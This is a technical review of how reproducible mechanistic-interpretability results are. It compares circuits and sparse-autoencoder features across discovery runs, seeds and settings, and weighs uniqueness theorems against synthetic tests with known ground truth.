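# Stability of Circuits and Features Across Discovery Runs, Seeds and Settings

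## Circuits, features and how two results are compared

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by describing its internal parts, mostly as circuits and features. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural noun. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the lists of numbers it computes between input and output), together with the inputs on which that direction is active. Much of the search for circuits and features is now automated. The stability of an automated method is the degree to which its output stays the same when something that should not matter changes.

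The output often changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran two variants of one circuit-finding method on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the same task and otherwise identical settings. One variant returned a circuit of 5 connections and the other a circuit of 20, with only one connection in common. The small circuit's answer differs from the full network's on 10% of the prompts and the large one's on 11%, so accuracy gives little reason to choose between them.

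Views differ on whether to believe one of these circuits over the other because it alone reappears on every rerun. On a modest view, agreement between runs is only a reproducibility check. A result that changes from run to run is unreliable, and one that does not has passed a minimum test. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes recent calls for reproducible claims, which require this kind of test. On a stronger view, agreement is a reason to prefer one explanation over others that fit the evidence equally well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, lean towards this view. They argue that a feature which keeps emerging across runs is more likely to reflect something stable in the data than an accident of one run. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found disagreement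 between runs and recommend treating features as a useful way of dividing up activations, without claiming that the network "truly" uses them.

A method with no random step gives the same result every time, whether or not that result is right. When results differ, the cause may be non-identifiability, where several explanations fit all the evidence no matter how much data is collected, but Méloux and colleagues point out that small samples and rough approximations also produce disagreement.

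### Finding a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that most circuit studies follow. Researchers first pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric for how strongly the network shows it. They then draw the network as a graph of its components. In a transformer such as GPT-2 small, the components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Each component reads the sum of earlier components' outputs and adds its own output to that sum, so an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each attention head's three inputs separately.

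Each prompt has a clean version and a corrupted one, which keeps the same form but removes or reverses the reason for the answer. Three tasks recur in this literature. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the scores below for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Clean prompt and expected answer | Corrupted prompt | Metric | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
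| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "After Mary and John reached the station, John handed a ticket to" → "Mary" | The second "John" becomes a third name | Score of "Mary" minus score of "John" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → any number above 41 | The first year becomes 1701 | Probability of valid years minus probability of invalid ones | 0.81 | −0.46 |
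| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of agreeing verbs minus probability of the others | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The IOI metric uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities.

Researchers test an edge with activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three passes through the network. In the first two passes, the researcher runs the clean prompt and then the corrupted one, storing the activations. The third pass repeats the clean prompt with one activation replaced by its corrupted counterpart. If the metric drops sharply, the behaviour depended on that activation. Researchers also patch in the other direction, restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, to test whether the part is sufficient rather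 than necessary.

Patching is one form of ablation, which means replacing an internal activation to see what depends on it. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation's value on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer the last, arguing that zeros and averages can push a network into states it would never otherwise reach.

Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps the edges above a threshold, and these form the circuit. The researcher then ablates all the other edges at once and measures faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues scale faithfulness so that 0 is the full network's score on corrupted prompts and 1 is its score on clean ones. An IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.2 would get (3.2 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.84. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach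 at least 0.85 with 1 to 2% of the edges.

Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and the methods differ mainly in how they deal with this.

**ACDC** (Automatic Circuit Discovery), Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. It ablates one incoming edge at a time and permanently deletes the edge if this changes the network's output probabilities by less than a threshold τ. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions already in place, so the order of testing can affect the result, as it did in one of their cases.

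*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduces **edge attribution patching** (EAP), which estimates the effect of ablating each edge without performing the ablation. EAP multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient of the metric, which is a linear approximation around the clean run. Scoring every edge for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The circuit consists of the k edges with the largest average scores, ignoring sign.

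**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) is a refinement of EAP by Hanna and colleagues. The gradient at the clean prompt can be close to zero even where an ablation would have a large effect, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. One version blends the two inputs, and another blends the internal activations. The two runs on GPT-2 small described above differ only in this choice.

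### Learning a dictionary of features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. With an activation vector x, an encoder matrix E, a decoder matrix D and bias vectors b and c, it is:

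z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first equation turns x into a list z of feature strengths, usually far longer than x. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the columns of D, which form the dictionary, each weighted by its feature's strength. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4.

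Good reconstruction alone would not make z sparse, so the training loss of the ReLU version adds a penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher has to tune. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but also shrinks the strengths of those that remain. The TopK version uses only the first term as its loss. Its encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so k fixes the sparsity directly.

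### What can change between runs

The network under study stays the same, and only the analysis method runs again. Whether two separately trained networks contain the same circuits or features is a different question.

Runs can differ in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. For a sparse autoencoder, the seed sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose varied only the seed and trained all their autoencoders on the same data in the same order. In the preprint of the same paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the seed's effect to the loss having many separate low points where training can end. EAP and EAP-IG have no starting weights and return the same edges when the prompts and settings are fixed, so a new seed can change their results only by changing which prompts or corruptions are drawn.

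The sample of inputs can also change. Méloux and colleagues use the bootstrap, drawing 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and running the whole procedure on each. For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding change is in the training text. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* treats the training text as a cause of variation separate from the seed.

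The analyst also chooses settings. In circuit discovery, these include the type of ablation, the metric, the threshold, and whether to combine scores across prompts by sum or median. For sparse autoencoders, they include the dictionary size and the value of k.

The meaning of a disagreement between two results depends on what changed between the runs. The seed is irrelevant to the researcher's question, so any difference it causes counts against the method. A new sample of prompts is used to estimate the same thing as the old one, and any estimate varies somewhat between samples. A new setting may change the question, in which case two different circuits could both be correct. For example, Méloux and colleagues note that asking which edges carry the effect of a small corruption is different from asking which carry the effect of a large one.

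### Comparing circuits

The usual measure for circuits is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union. It divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 200 edges with 100 in common contain 300 different edges between them, so their index is 100/300, or 0.33. Two random selections of 200 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would share 200 × 200 / 32,491 edges on average, about 1.2, for an index of roughly 0.003. The index of 0.33 is therefore about a hundred times the chance level. Hanna and colleagues test the significance of an overlap by using the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability that random selection would produce one at least as large.

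Random picking is an easy standard to beat, though, because no method picks edges at random. When Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than under varied settings, the circuits contained only 464 distinct edges in total. Two random picks of 200 edges from those 464 would share about 86 and score 0.27, so 0.33 looks unremarkable. This second baseline is probably too strict, because returning to the same 464 edges is already a kind of agreement. A third baseline is the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the edge index for such pairs is often between 0.05 and 0.15, and that an index computed on components instead of edges starts at about 0.25. Two runs on the same task should score higher than these cross-task values before they are said to recover the same circuit.

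The index also depends on circuit size. The circuits of 5 and 20 edges score 0.042, but they could score at most 0.25, even if the larger circuit contained all 5 edges of the smaller one. And the index weights every edge equally, although some matter far more than others. For example, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often indispensable.

### Comparing dictionaries

The features of a sparse autoencoder come in no particular order, so the first step in comparing two dictionaries is to work out which features correspond. The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

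The simplest procedure pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features may share a partner. If one dictionary has five slightly different features for legal text and the other has one, all five count as matched. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose consider it the more principled choice, but report that the two procedures give nearly the same result on their autoencoders.

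Many papers then count the share of features whose counterpart has a cosine above 0.7. Such a match hardly ever occurs by chance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the average absolute cosine of two random vectors in 512 dimensions as 0.035, and even the best match among 16,384 random candidates would be only about 0.18. Still, two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are not especially close. They are about 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

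The percentage of features counted as "shared" depends heavily on the matching rule, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that rule. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if the encoder and the decoder, matched separately, both assign it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Jedryszek and Crook trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and applied both a loose and a strict rule to them. In one setup, 48% of features had a decoder neighbour with a cosine above 0.7, while 1.7% passed the strict test.

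Song and colleagues prefer an average to a cut-off. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the mean absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing. For two dictionaries of n features:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

This avoids an arbitrary threshold but hides the spread. A value of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a counterpart at 0.80, or that 70% have a perfect one and the other 30% have one at 0.33. Paulo and Belrose found a pattern closer to the second in their data, with one cluster of close matches and another of poor ones.

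With more than two runs, researchers can score each feature individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes one autoencoder as an anchor and records how often each of its features reappears in autoencoders trained with different seeds. A feature counts as reappearing if it matches a feature in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paper calls features stable if they reappear in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappear in at most 5%.

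### Comparing outputs

All of these measures compare the parts of circuits. Another approach compares what the parts do, and the two approaches can disagree. Hanna and colleagues describe an EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the components in the hand-built IOI circuit but has a faithfulness of zero. They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. The circuits for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and for naming a capital's country have a component overlap of 0.58. The first reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the second's task, but the second reaches only 0.2 on the first's, a difference that no symmetric measure of overlap could show.

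Bayat Makou and colleagues use the same kind of transfer test within a single task, running a circuit found on one set of inputs on another set. They also use an interchange test, which swaps internal activations between the two kinds of input to see whether the computation carries on as before. These tests are more demanding than comparing error rates. The 5-edge and 20-edge circuits depart from the full network on 10% and 11% of prompts, but they could disagree with each other on as few as 1% of prompts or as many as 21%, depending on how many of the prompts they fail on are the same.

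## When theory says two sparse autoencoders must agree

Under certain conditions, two sparse autoencoders with different starting weights must learn the same dictionary. These conditions come from sparse dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing that looks for a list of vectors that can rebuild every point in a dataset from a few vectors at a time. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a uniqueness theorem for this problem. Song and colleagues adapt the theorem to sparse autoencoders and conclude that the TopK version can learn the same features on every run.

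### The spark theorem

Let D be a dictionary of d vectors. Leaving out the bias, an autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as Dz, where the list of feature strengths z is called a code. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The theorem's main requirement is the spark condition, which must hold for all k-sparse codes z and z′:

if Dz = Dz′, then z = z′

The condition means that two different k-sparse codes never produce the same activation. The difference between two such codes has up to 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k vectors in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) therefore write the condition as spark(D) > 2k in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to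 Improve Feature Consistency*.

Suppose that a dictionary D with this property generated the data from k-sparse codes, and that the codes are varied enough. Suppose also that another dictionary D′ of the same size rebuilds every data point exactly, again with k-sparse codes. Then

D′ = DPS and z′ = S⁻¹Pᵀz

where P changes the order of the vectors and S their scale. The two dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale, and so are the codes. Song and colleagues assume that both dictionaries meet the spark condition, but in Hillar and Sommer's original only D has to.

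When there are more vectors than dimensions, an activation can be built as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, but sparsity rules out nearly all of them. For example, a dictionary might have three vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel. If each data point can combine two of the vectors, the data fill the plane, and many other sets of three vectors would rebuild the data just as well. If each data point uses only one vector, the data lie on three lines through the origin, and any dictionary of three vectors that rebuilds the data one vector at a time must have a vector along each line.

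For larger k, the lines become k-dimensional subspaces, one for each of the C(d, k) ways to choose k of the dictionary's d vectors. Hillar and Sommer's proof uses k · C(d, k) data points from each subspace. The rival dictionary D′ also has only C(d, k) combinations of k vectors, so at least k of those points must share a combination in D′. Those k points are enough to fix the subspace, so D and D′ have the same subspaces. Where subspaces overlap in a single line, that line must be the direction of one vector in each dictionary.

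### The assumptions and real autoencoders

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an autoencoder towards the theorem's conditions, because the TopK step enforces k-sparsity and the loss drives the reconstruction error towards zero. They derive the spark condition from a "round-trip property", which means that decoding a code and then encoding the result gives back the same code. The derivation is valid if the round trip works for every k-sparse code, but low reconstruction error does not guarantee this. If an autoencoder encodes x as z and rebuilds x exactly, encoding the result gives z again whatever the dictionary is. Exact reconstruction therefore guarantees the round trip only for codes that the encoder outputs, while the spark condition also covers combinations of features that never occur.

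*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix meets the spark condition if the activations have at least 2k dimensions, so a random dictionary would almost certainly meet it. But a trained dictionary is not random, and checking whether a given dictionary meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method stays feasible as dictionaries grow.

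The reconstruction error of real autoencoders is far from zero. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 features and k = 40 on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. On activations scaled to length 1, the mean squared error was 0.166, so a typical error vector was about 40% as long as the activation.

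Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to inexact reconstruction. If the error on every data point is below some limit, each true vector has a learned counterpart whose distance from it is at most a constant times the error. The constant depends on the dictionary and the data, and computing it is infeasible at realistic sizes. One of their examples shows why the limit is needed. When the true vectors are perpendicular, have length 1 and occur one at a time, an error of 0.71 allows a single learned vector between two true ones to replace both.

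**Known k.** The theorem applies to dictionaries with the same k and number of vectors, but researchers have to choose both without knowing the right values. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a version in which both can vary. They assume that the activations come from a sparse dictionary with M vectors, at most K of them active at once, and that the data contain sufficiently varied examples of every combination of K features. Then no other dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly can use fewer than K vectors per input, and one with fewer than M vectors must use at least 2K on some inputs.

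This leaves out dictionaries that are too large, which can contain the true vectors plus others. Garfinkle and Hillar cover these, but their guarantee weakens quickly as surplus vectors are added. In one arrangement they analyse, the learned dictionary is guaranteed to contain k − 1 fewer true vectors for each surplus vector. With 4,096 true vectors and k = 40, 106 surplus vectors would leave no guarantee.

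Peng and colleagues prove that, even when a dictionary is too small and inexact, training still recovers the most common features if k is right and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee covers a feature if it is active more often, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the dictionary's capacity combined. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Their simulations recovered a much larger share.

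The theory assumes enough varied data. Hillar and Sommer's construction uses k · C(d, k)² data points. For d = 16 and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, so it uses 3 × 560² = 940,800 points. If the codes have random strengths, k + 1 points for each combination are enough with probability one, or 2,240 in this example. The table applies both formulas to three experiments.

| Experiment | d | k | Combinations, C(d, k) | k · C(d, k)² | (k + 1) · C(d, k) | Data points used |
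|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, synthetic data | 16 | 3 | 560 | 940,800 | 2,240 | 50,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, synthetic data | 100 | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 100,000 |
| Nelson and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 4,096 | 40 | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ | 1 × 10⁹⁸ | 512 million |

At realistic sizes, no dataset could contain even one example of each combination. Garfinkle and Hillar show that as few as d combinations can be enough, as long as each feature is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it. But their proof requires so many data points per combination that the total for the Pythia autoencoder would be about 5 × 10¹⁰¹.

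These sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, 50,000 points were enough for a close match to the true dictionary, although the adapted theorem's bound is 940,800. A total of 10¹⁹⁴ therefore means only that this theorem does not guarantee agreement between real autoencoders, which may still have enough data to agree.

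Training data that lack variety can leave a feature's vector undetermined, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose a "jazz" feature is active only when a "music" feature is. Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary can then subtract any multiple of the music vector from the jazz vector and compensate by strengthening the music feature whenever jazz is active. The reconstruction, the number of active features and the inputs on which each feature is active all stay the same. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have equal length, subtracting the music vector once gives a jazz vector with a cosine of 0.71 to the original, barely above the usual 0.7 cut-off for a match.

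### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

Nelson and colleagues start from agreement between runs instead of a true dictionary. They consider two autoencoders trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The model is nearly identifiable if some reordering Π of the features, possibly with sign changes, gives

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every input x

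‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

The same Π must align both the codes and the dictionaries. The tolerances ε_z and ε_D determine how strict the definition is, since any two autoencoders of bounded size would pass if the tolerances were large enough. Researchers can check this agreement on real activations, even though the true features are unknown.

The definition includes the codes because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which, given any encoder, another encoder has the same k and the same reconstruction error but different active features on some inputs. Their construction places four vectors in one plane. In a simple version, two of the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other two point along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The point (3, 3) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 3 times (0, 1), but it is also (2, 1) plus (1, 2). Both sums are exact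 and use two features, but they have no feature in common.

This dictionary violates the spark condition, and the theorem does not show that trained dictionaries resemble it. Still, codes agree less than dictionaries in practice. Between TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the mean cosine of matched vectors was 0.813, while the sets of active features had a Jaccard index of 0.398, or about 23 shared features out of the 40 active per input. Some of the mismatch must come from vectors that have no good counterpart in the other dictionary. A synthetic experiment better separates the effect of the dictionaries from that of the encoders. Nelson and colleagues used a variant of TopK that allows negative strengths, and the dictionaries agreed at 0.935 but the active features at only 0.487. When they kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that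 picks features one at a time, the overlap of active features rose to 0.914.

To guarantee stable codes, the theory needs something stronger than the spark condition, which rules out exact overlaps between combinations but allows near ones. The restricted isometry property limits near overlaps too:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every k-sparse z

A small δ means that any k vectors in the dictionary are close to perpendicular, so changing a code changes the activation by a similar amount. Checking every combination is again infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for the features active on either of any two observed inputs. The guarantee therefore covers only the distribution of inputs on which the autoencoder was trained.

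Under this relaxed condition, Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders with low enough error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and that the remaining differences shrink to zero as the error does. The proof also needs varied data. For every feature, there must be two inputs that share that active feature and no other, and the strengths within each combination of active features must vary in all k directions. While formalising the argument in the proof checker Lean, they found that their original version of this last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

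The theorem does not cover the paper's own Pythia autoencoders. For k = 40, even with an ideal dictionary, it requires an error no larger than roughly 1% of an activation's length, and the TopK autoencoder's error was about 40%. Like the sample sizes above, this limit is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary.

Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles that keep ordinary autoencoders from being identifiable, or at least keep the theory from applying to them:

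- Most autoencoders allow only positive feature strengths, so they often learn two nearly opposite vectors to represent the two directions of one line. An exactly opposite pair adds up to zero, which violates the spark condition for any k.
- Nothing in the usual training loss keeps vectors that are active together close to perpendicular, and little is known about whether trained dictionaries have this property.
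- Finding the best sparse code is a hard problem even when the dictionary is known, and an encoder with a single matrix may be too simple to solve it.

### Local optima

Uniqueness theorems describe dictionaries that already have zero or very low error, but do not establish whether training finds one. The loss is non-convex and has many separate low points, so gradient descent may stop at one that is not the lowest. Two runs can then disagree even if the best dictionary is unique. Hillar and Sommer leave the question of convergence open for this reason.

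Wang and colleagues provide an example in the synthetic experiment listed above. Its true dictionary consists of 100 random vectors in 80 dimensions, so it almost certainly meets the spark condition for k = 5. They trained ordinary TopK autoencoders with ten seeds, and the mean matched cosine was 0.572 between runs and 0.479 with the true dictionary. A version trained to learn its features in a fixed order reached 0.814 with the true dictionary, and its reconstruction error was 0.007, compared with 0.026 for the ordinary autoencoders. The ordinary runs had therefore missed better solutions. In another synthetic test by the same researchers, however, the ordered version had a higher error than the baselines.

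Better training can help when runs disagree because of local optima, but not when they disagree because of non-identifiability, where different dictionaries fit equally well. Comparing the runs' losses only partly distinguishes these causes. If one run has a clearly higher loss, it has not reached the minimum. If the losses are equal, the runs may have found two equally good solutions or two equally poor ones. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining cause of disagreement on real activations, although they acknowledge that their autoencoders may be too small.

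### Agreement without truth

The spark theorem assumes that a sparse dictionary generated the data. If that is true and the other conditions hold, any two exact solutions agree because both equal the true dictionary. The theorem does not establish that the assumption is true. Peng and colleagues, who adopt it as a postulate, stress that their uniqueness result does not prove that such underlying features exist, and they note that one could even read so strong a conclusion as evidence against their existence. Persistent disagreement between runs shows that at least one condition fails, but not whether the problem is in the assumption, the data or the training.

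Agreement between runs also does not show that the premise holds, or that the codes are correct where it does. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder on activations built from known features. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the network stores them in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. These two partly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder at the minimum of its loss rebuilds this activation exactly with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. All runs that reached this solution would agree, and all would miss the third feature, whose true strength is 0.8. The opposite vectors violate the spark condition, so the example does not contradict the theorem. Cui and colleagues prove that the minimum is unique and recovers the true features in the limit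 where features are so rare that hardly any input contains more than one.

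## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot check whether the features that reappear from run to run are correct. They can check this on synthetic activations, which they build from features they choose. They train several autoencoders on this data, then compare each dictionary with the others and with the true one. For circuits, they can use networks small enough for them to list every explanation that fits.

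### Recovery and agreement in synthetic dictionaries

Song and colleagues started with a true dictionary of random vectors. To make each data point, they picked k of the vectors at random, gave each a random strength and added them up. They scored recovery with the same formula as agreement (PW-MCC), except that one of the two dictionaries was the true one.

In the simplest experiment, the true dictionary had 16 vectors in 8 dimensions, and each data point used 3 of them. The autoencoders had the right dictionary size, and the TopK version also had the right k. Across five seeds, the TopK autoencoder reached a recovery of 0.97 and the standard ReLU autoencoder reached 0.63. Recovery and agreement between seeds rose together during training and ended at similar values.

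The score of 0.63 is barely better than chance. Random vectors in 8 dimensions are often fairly close to each other, and two random dictionaries of 16 vectors would score roughly 0.6 under the best pairing. Agreement ranks the two methods correctly, but this is an easy case because the other method is almost perfect. The ranking of the two methods also may not carry over to real networks, since Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones on language models.

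Song and colleagues then gave TopK autoencoders dictionaries of the wrong size:

| Dictionary | True vectors | Learned vectors | k | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the dictionary is too large, runs can disagree even though each is nearly right. Song and colleagues call the cause selection ambiguity. Suppose there are two true vectors, A and B, at right angles, and the autoencoder has room for four. One run might learn three copies of A and one of B, and another run one copy of A and three of B. Both runs have learned A and B, so both have a recovery of 1. But a one-to-one pairing can match only one A with an A and one B with a B. The two spare copies of A are then paired with the two spare copies of B, and agreement falls to 0.5.

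Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 may come from the scoring. Recovery counts only the best partner of each true vector, so 80 of the 160 learned vectors do not affect it, while agreement counts all 160. An autoencoder with 80 perfect vectors and 80 useless ones would have perfect recovery and mediocre agreement, even with no duplicates. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger synthetic benchmark, uses the same recovery score but also measures uniqueness, which is the number of different true features that are the best match for at least one learned vector, divided by the number of learned vectors. The four-vector dictionaries above would have a uniqueness of 0.5.

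Agreement and recovery both fall when a dictionary is too small to hold every true feature, but they do not always move together. In a follow-up with the same numbers of true and learned vectors, Song and colleagues sorted the 800 true vectors into clusters and built each data point from a single cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed between 0.740 and 0.747.

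This recovery score is also close to chance. The data had 20 dimensions, and 80 random vectors, each matched to the closest of 800 others, would have an average cosine of about 0.67. With 100 clusters, each cluster contains only 8 vectors, and each data point uses 8. All the vectors in a cluster are therefore always active together, so the data determine only the subspace they span, not the individual vectors. The recovery of 0.746 in this case cannot mean that the autoencoders found the true features, even though agreement was at its highest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a related synthetic case in which autoencoders recover a subspace but differ on the features within it.

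Real features also differ greatly in how often they occur. When Song and colleagues made some clusters more common than others, the number of learned vectors per cluster grew roughly as the 1.4th power of the cluster's frequency. A cluster twice as common as another therefore got about 2.6 times as many vectors, and its features were easier to recover. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true features and 1,000 learned ones, more frequently active features were also more consistent between runs.

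Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that recovery depends heavily on how often features occur, even when the dictionary is the right size. Their data contained 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000. Three other architectures recovered 7 to 9% with the same varied frequencies. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, and most of the features they missed were rare. Korznikov and colleagues did not compare seeds, but agreement between seeds could not have revealed this problem, because a feature that every run misses is absent from all the dictionaries and so cannot lower their agreement.

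Song and colleagues treat agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery, and a simple example shows why it often is one. If two learned vectors each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same true vector and their errors point in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. But if their errors are the same, the two vectors agree perfectly, no matter how far they are from the true vector.

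### From average scores to single features

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether a particular feature's reappearance is a reason to trust it, which the averages do not show. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, they built data from 512 true features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time, and trained two TopK autoencoders with the correct dictionary size and k. They measured each learned vector's similarity to its counterpart in the other autoencoder and to its counterpart among the true features. The two similarities had a correlation of 0.625.

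The square of this correlation is 0.39, so a linear prediction from a vector's agreement accounts for 39% of the variation in how close the vector is to a true feature. Agreement is useful evidence on average, but many stable features could still be wrong and many unstable ones right.

Marks and colleagues found some learned vectors that were stable but wrong. Each autoencoder had a cluster of about 15 vectors, or 3% of the dictionary, that closely resembled vectors in the other autoencoder but no true feature. Some starting weights led to a cluster of only about 5. These vectors were rarely active, so checking activity would probably have caught many that the agreement check missed.

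Runs with many inactive features early in training tended to fall in the larger cluster. When Marks and colleagues restarted these runs with new weights, the correlation rose to 0.668, which still leaves 55% of the variation unexplained. They had not yet trained the autoencoders to agree, so this improvement came from the restarts alone.

Their full method, **mutual feature regularization**, combines the restarts with a penalty on disagreement. It trains N autoencoders in parallel and adds the following term to their loss:

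α · average over pairs of (1 − MMCS)

MMCS is the mean cosine between each vector of one dictionary and its nearest neighbour in the other, and α sets the weight of the penalty. On the synthetic data, the method recovered more true features than ordinary training, and the cluster of shared errors disappeared. On activations from GPT-2 small, it reduced the reconstruction error by up to 21%, but nobody can check whether it recovered the true features there.

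Two autoencoders trained separately might agree because the data led both to the same feature. With this penalty, however, they might agree because the training objective rewards similarity, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence that a feature is real.

### Runs that share an error

The choice of sparsity can make a whole dictionary wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied autoencoders that allow fewer active features than the data contain. In one example, two features, A and B, are at right angles and equally strong. A is active alone on 40% of inputs and with B on another 40%. B is never active alone, and the remaining 20% of inputs contain neither.

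Suppose the autoencoder has two vectors but can use only one per input. If it learns the true vectors, A and B, it fails to rebuild the inputs that contain both features. But if it learns A and the diagonal A + B, it rebuilds every input exactly. No other pair of directions does this, so all runs that reach the minimum will learn the same pair. None of them will recover B, since the diagonal has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. The spark theorem guarantees that these runs agree, because each data point is a multiple of one vector from the wrong dictionary.

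Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found the problem when k was only slightly too low. They built data from five perpendicular features, with an average of 2 active per input, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the others. They started an autoencoder at the true dictionary but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active features per input. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the vectors for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, their vectors gained a negative component of it instead.

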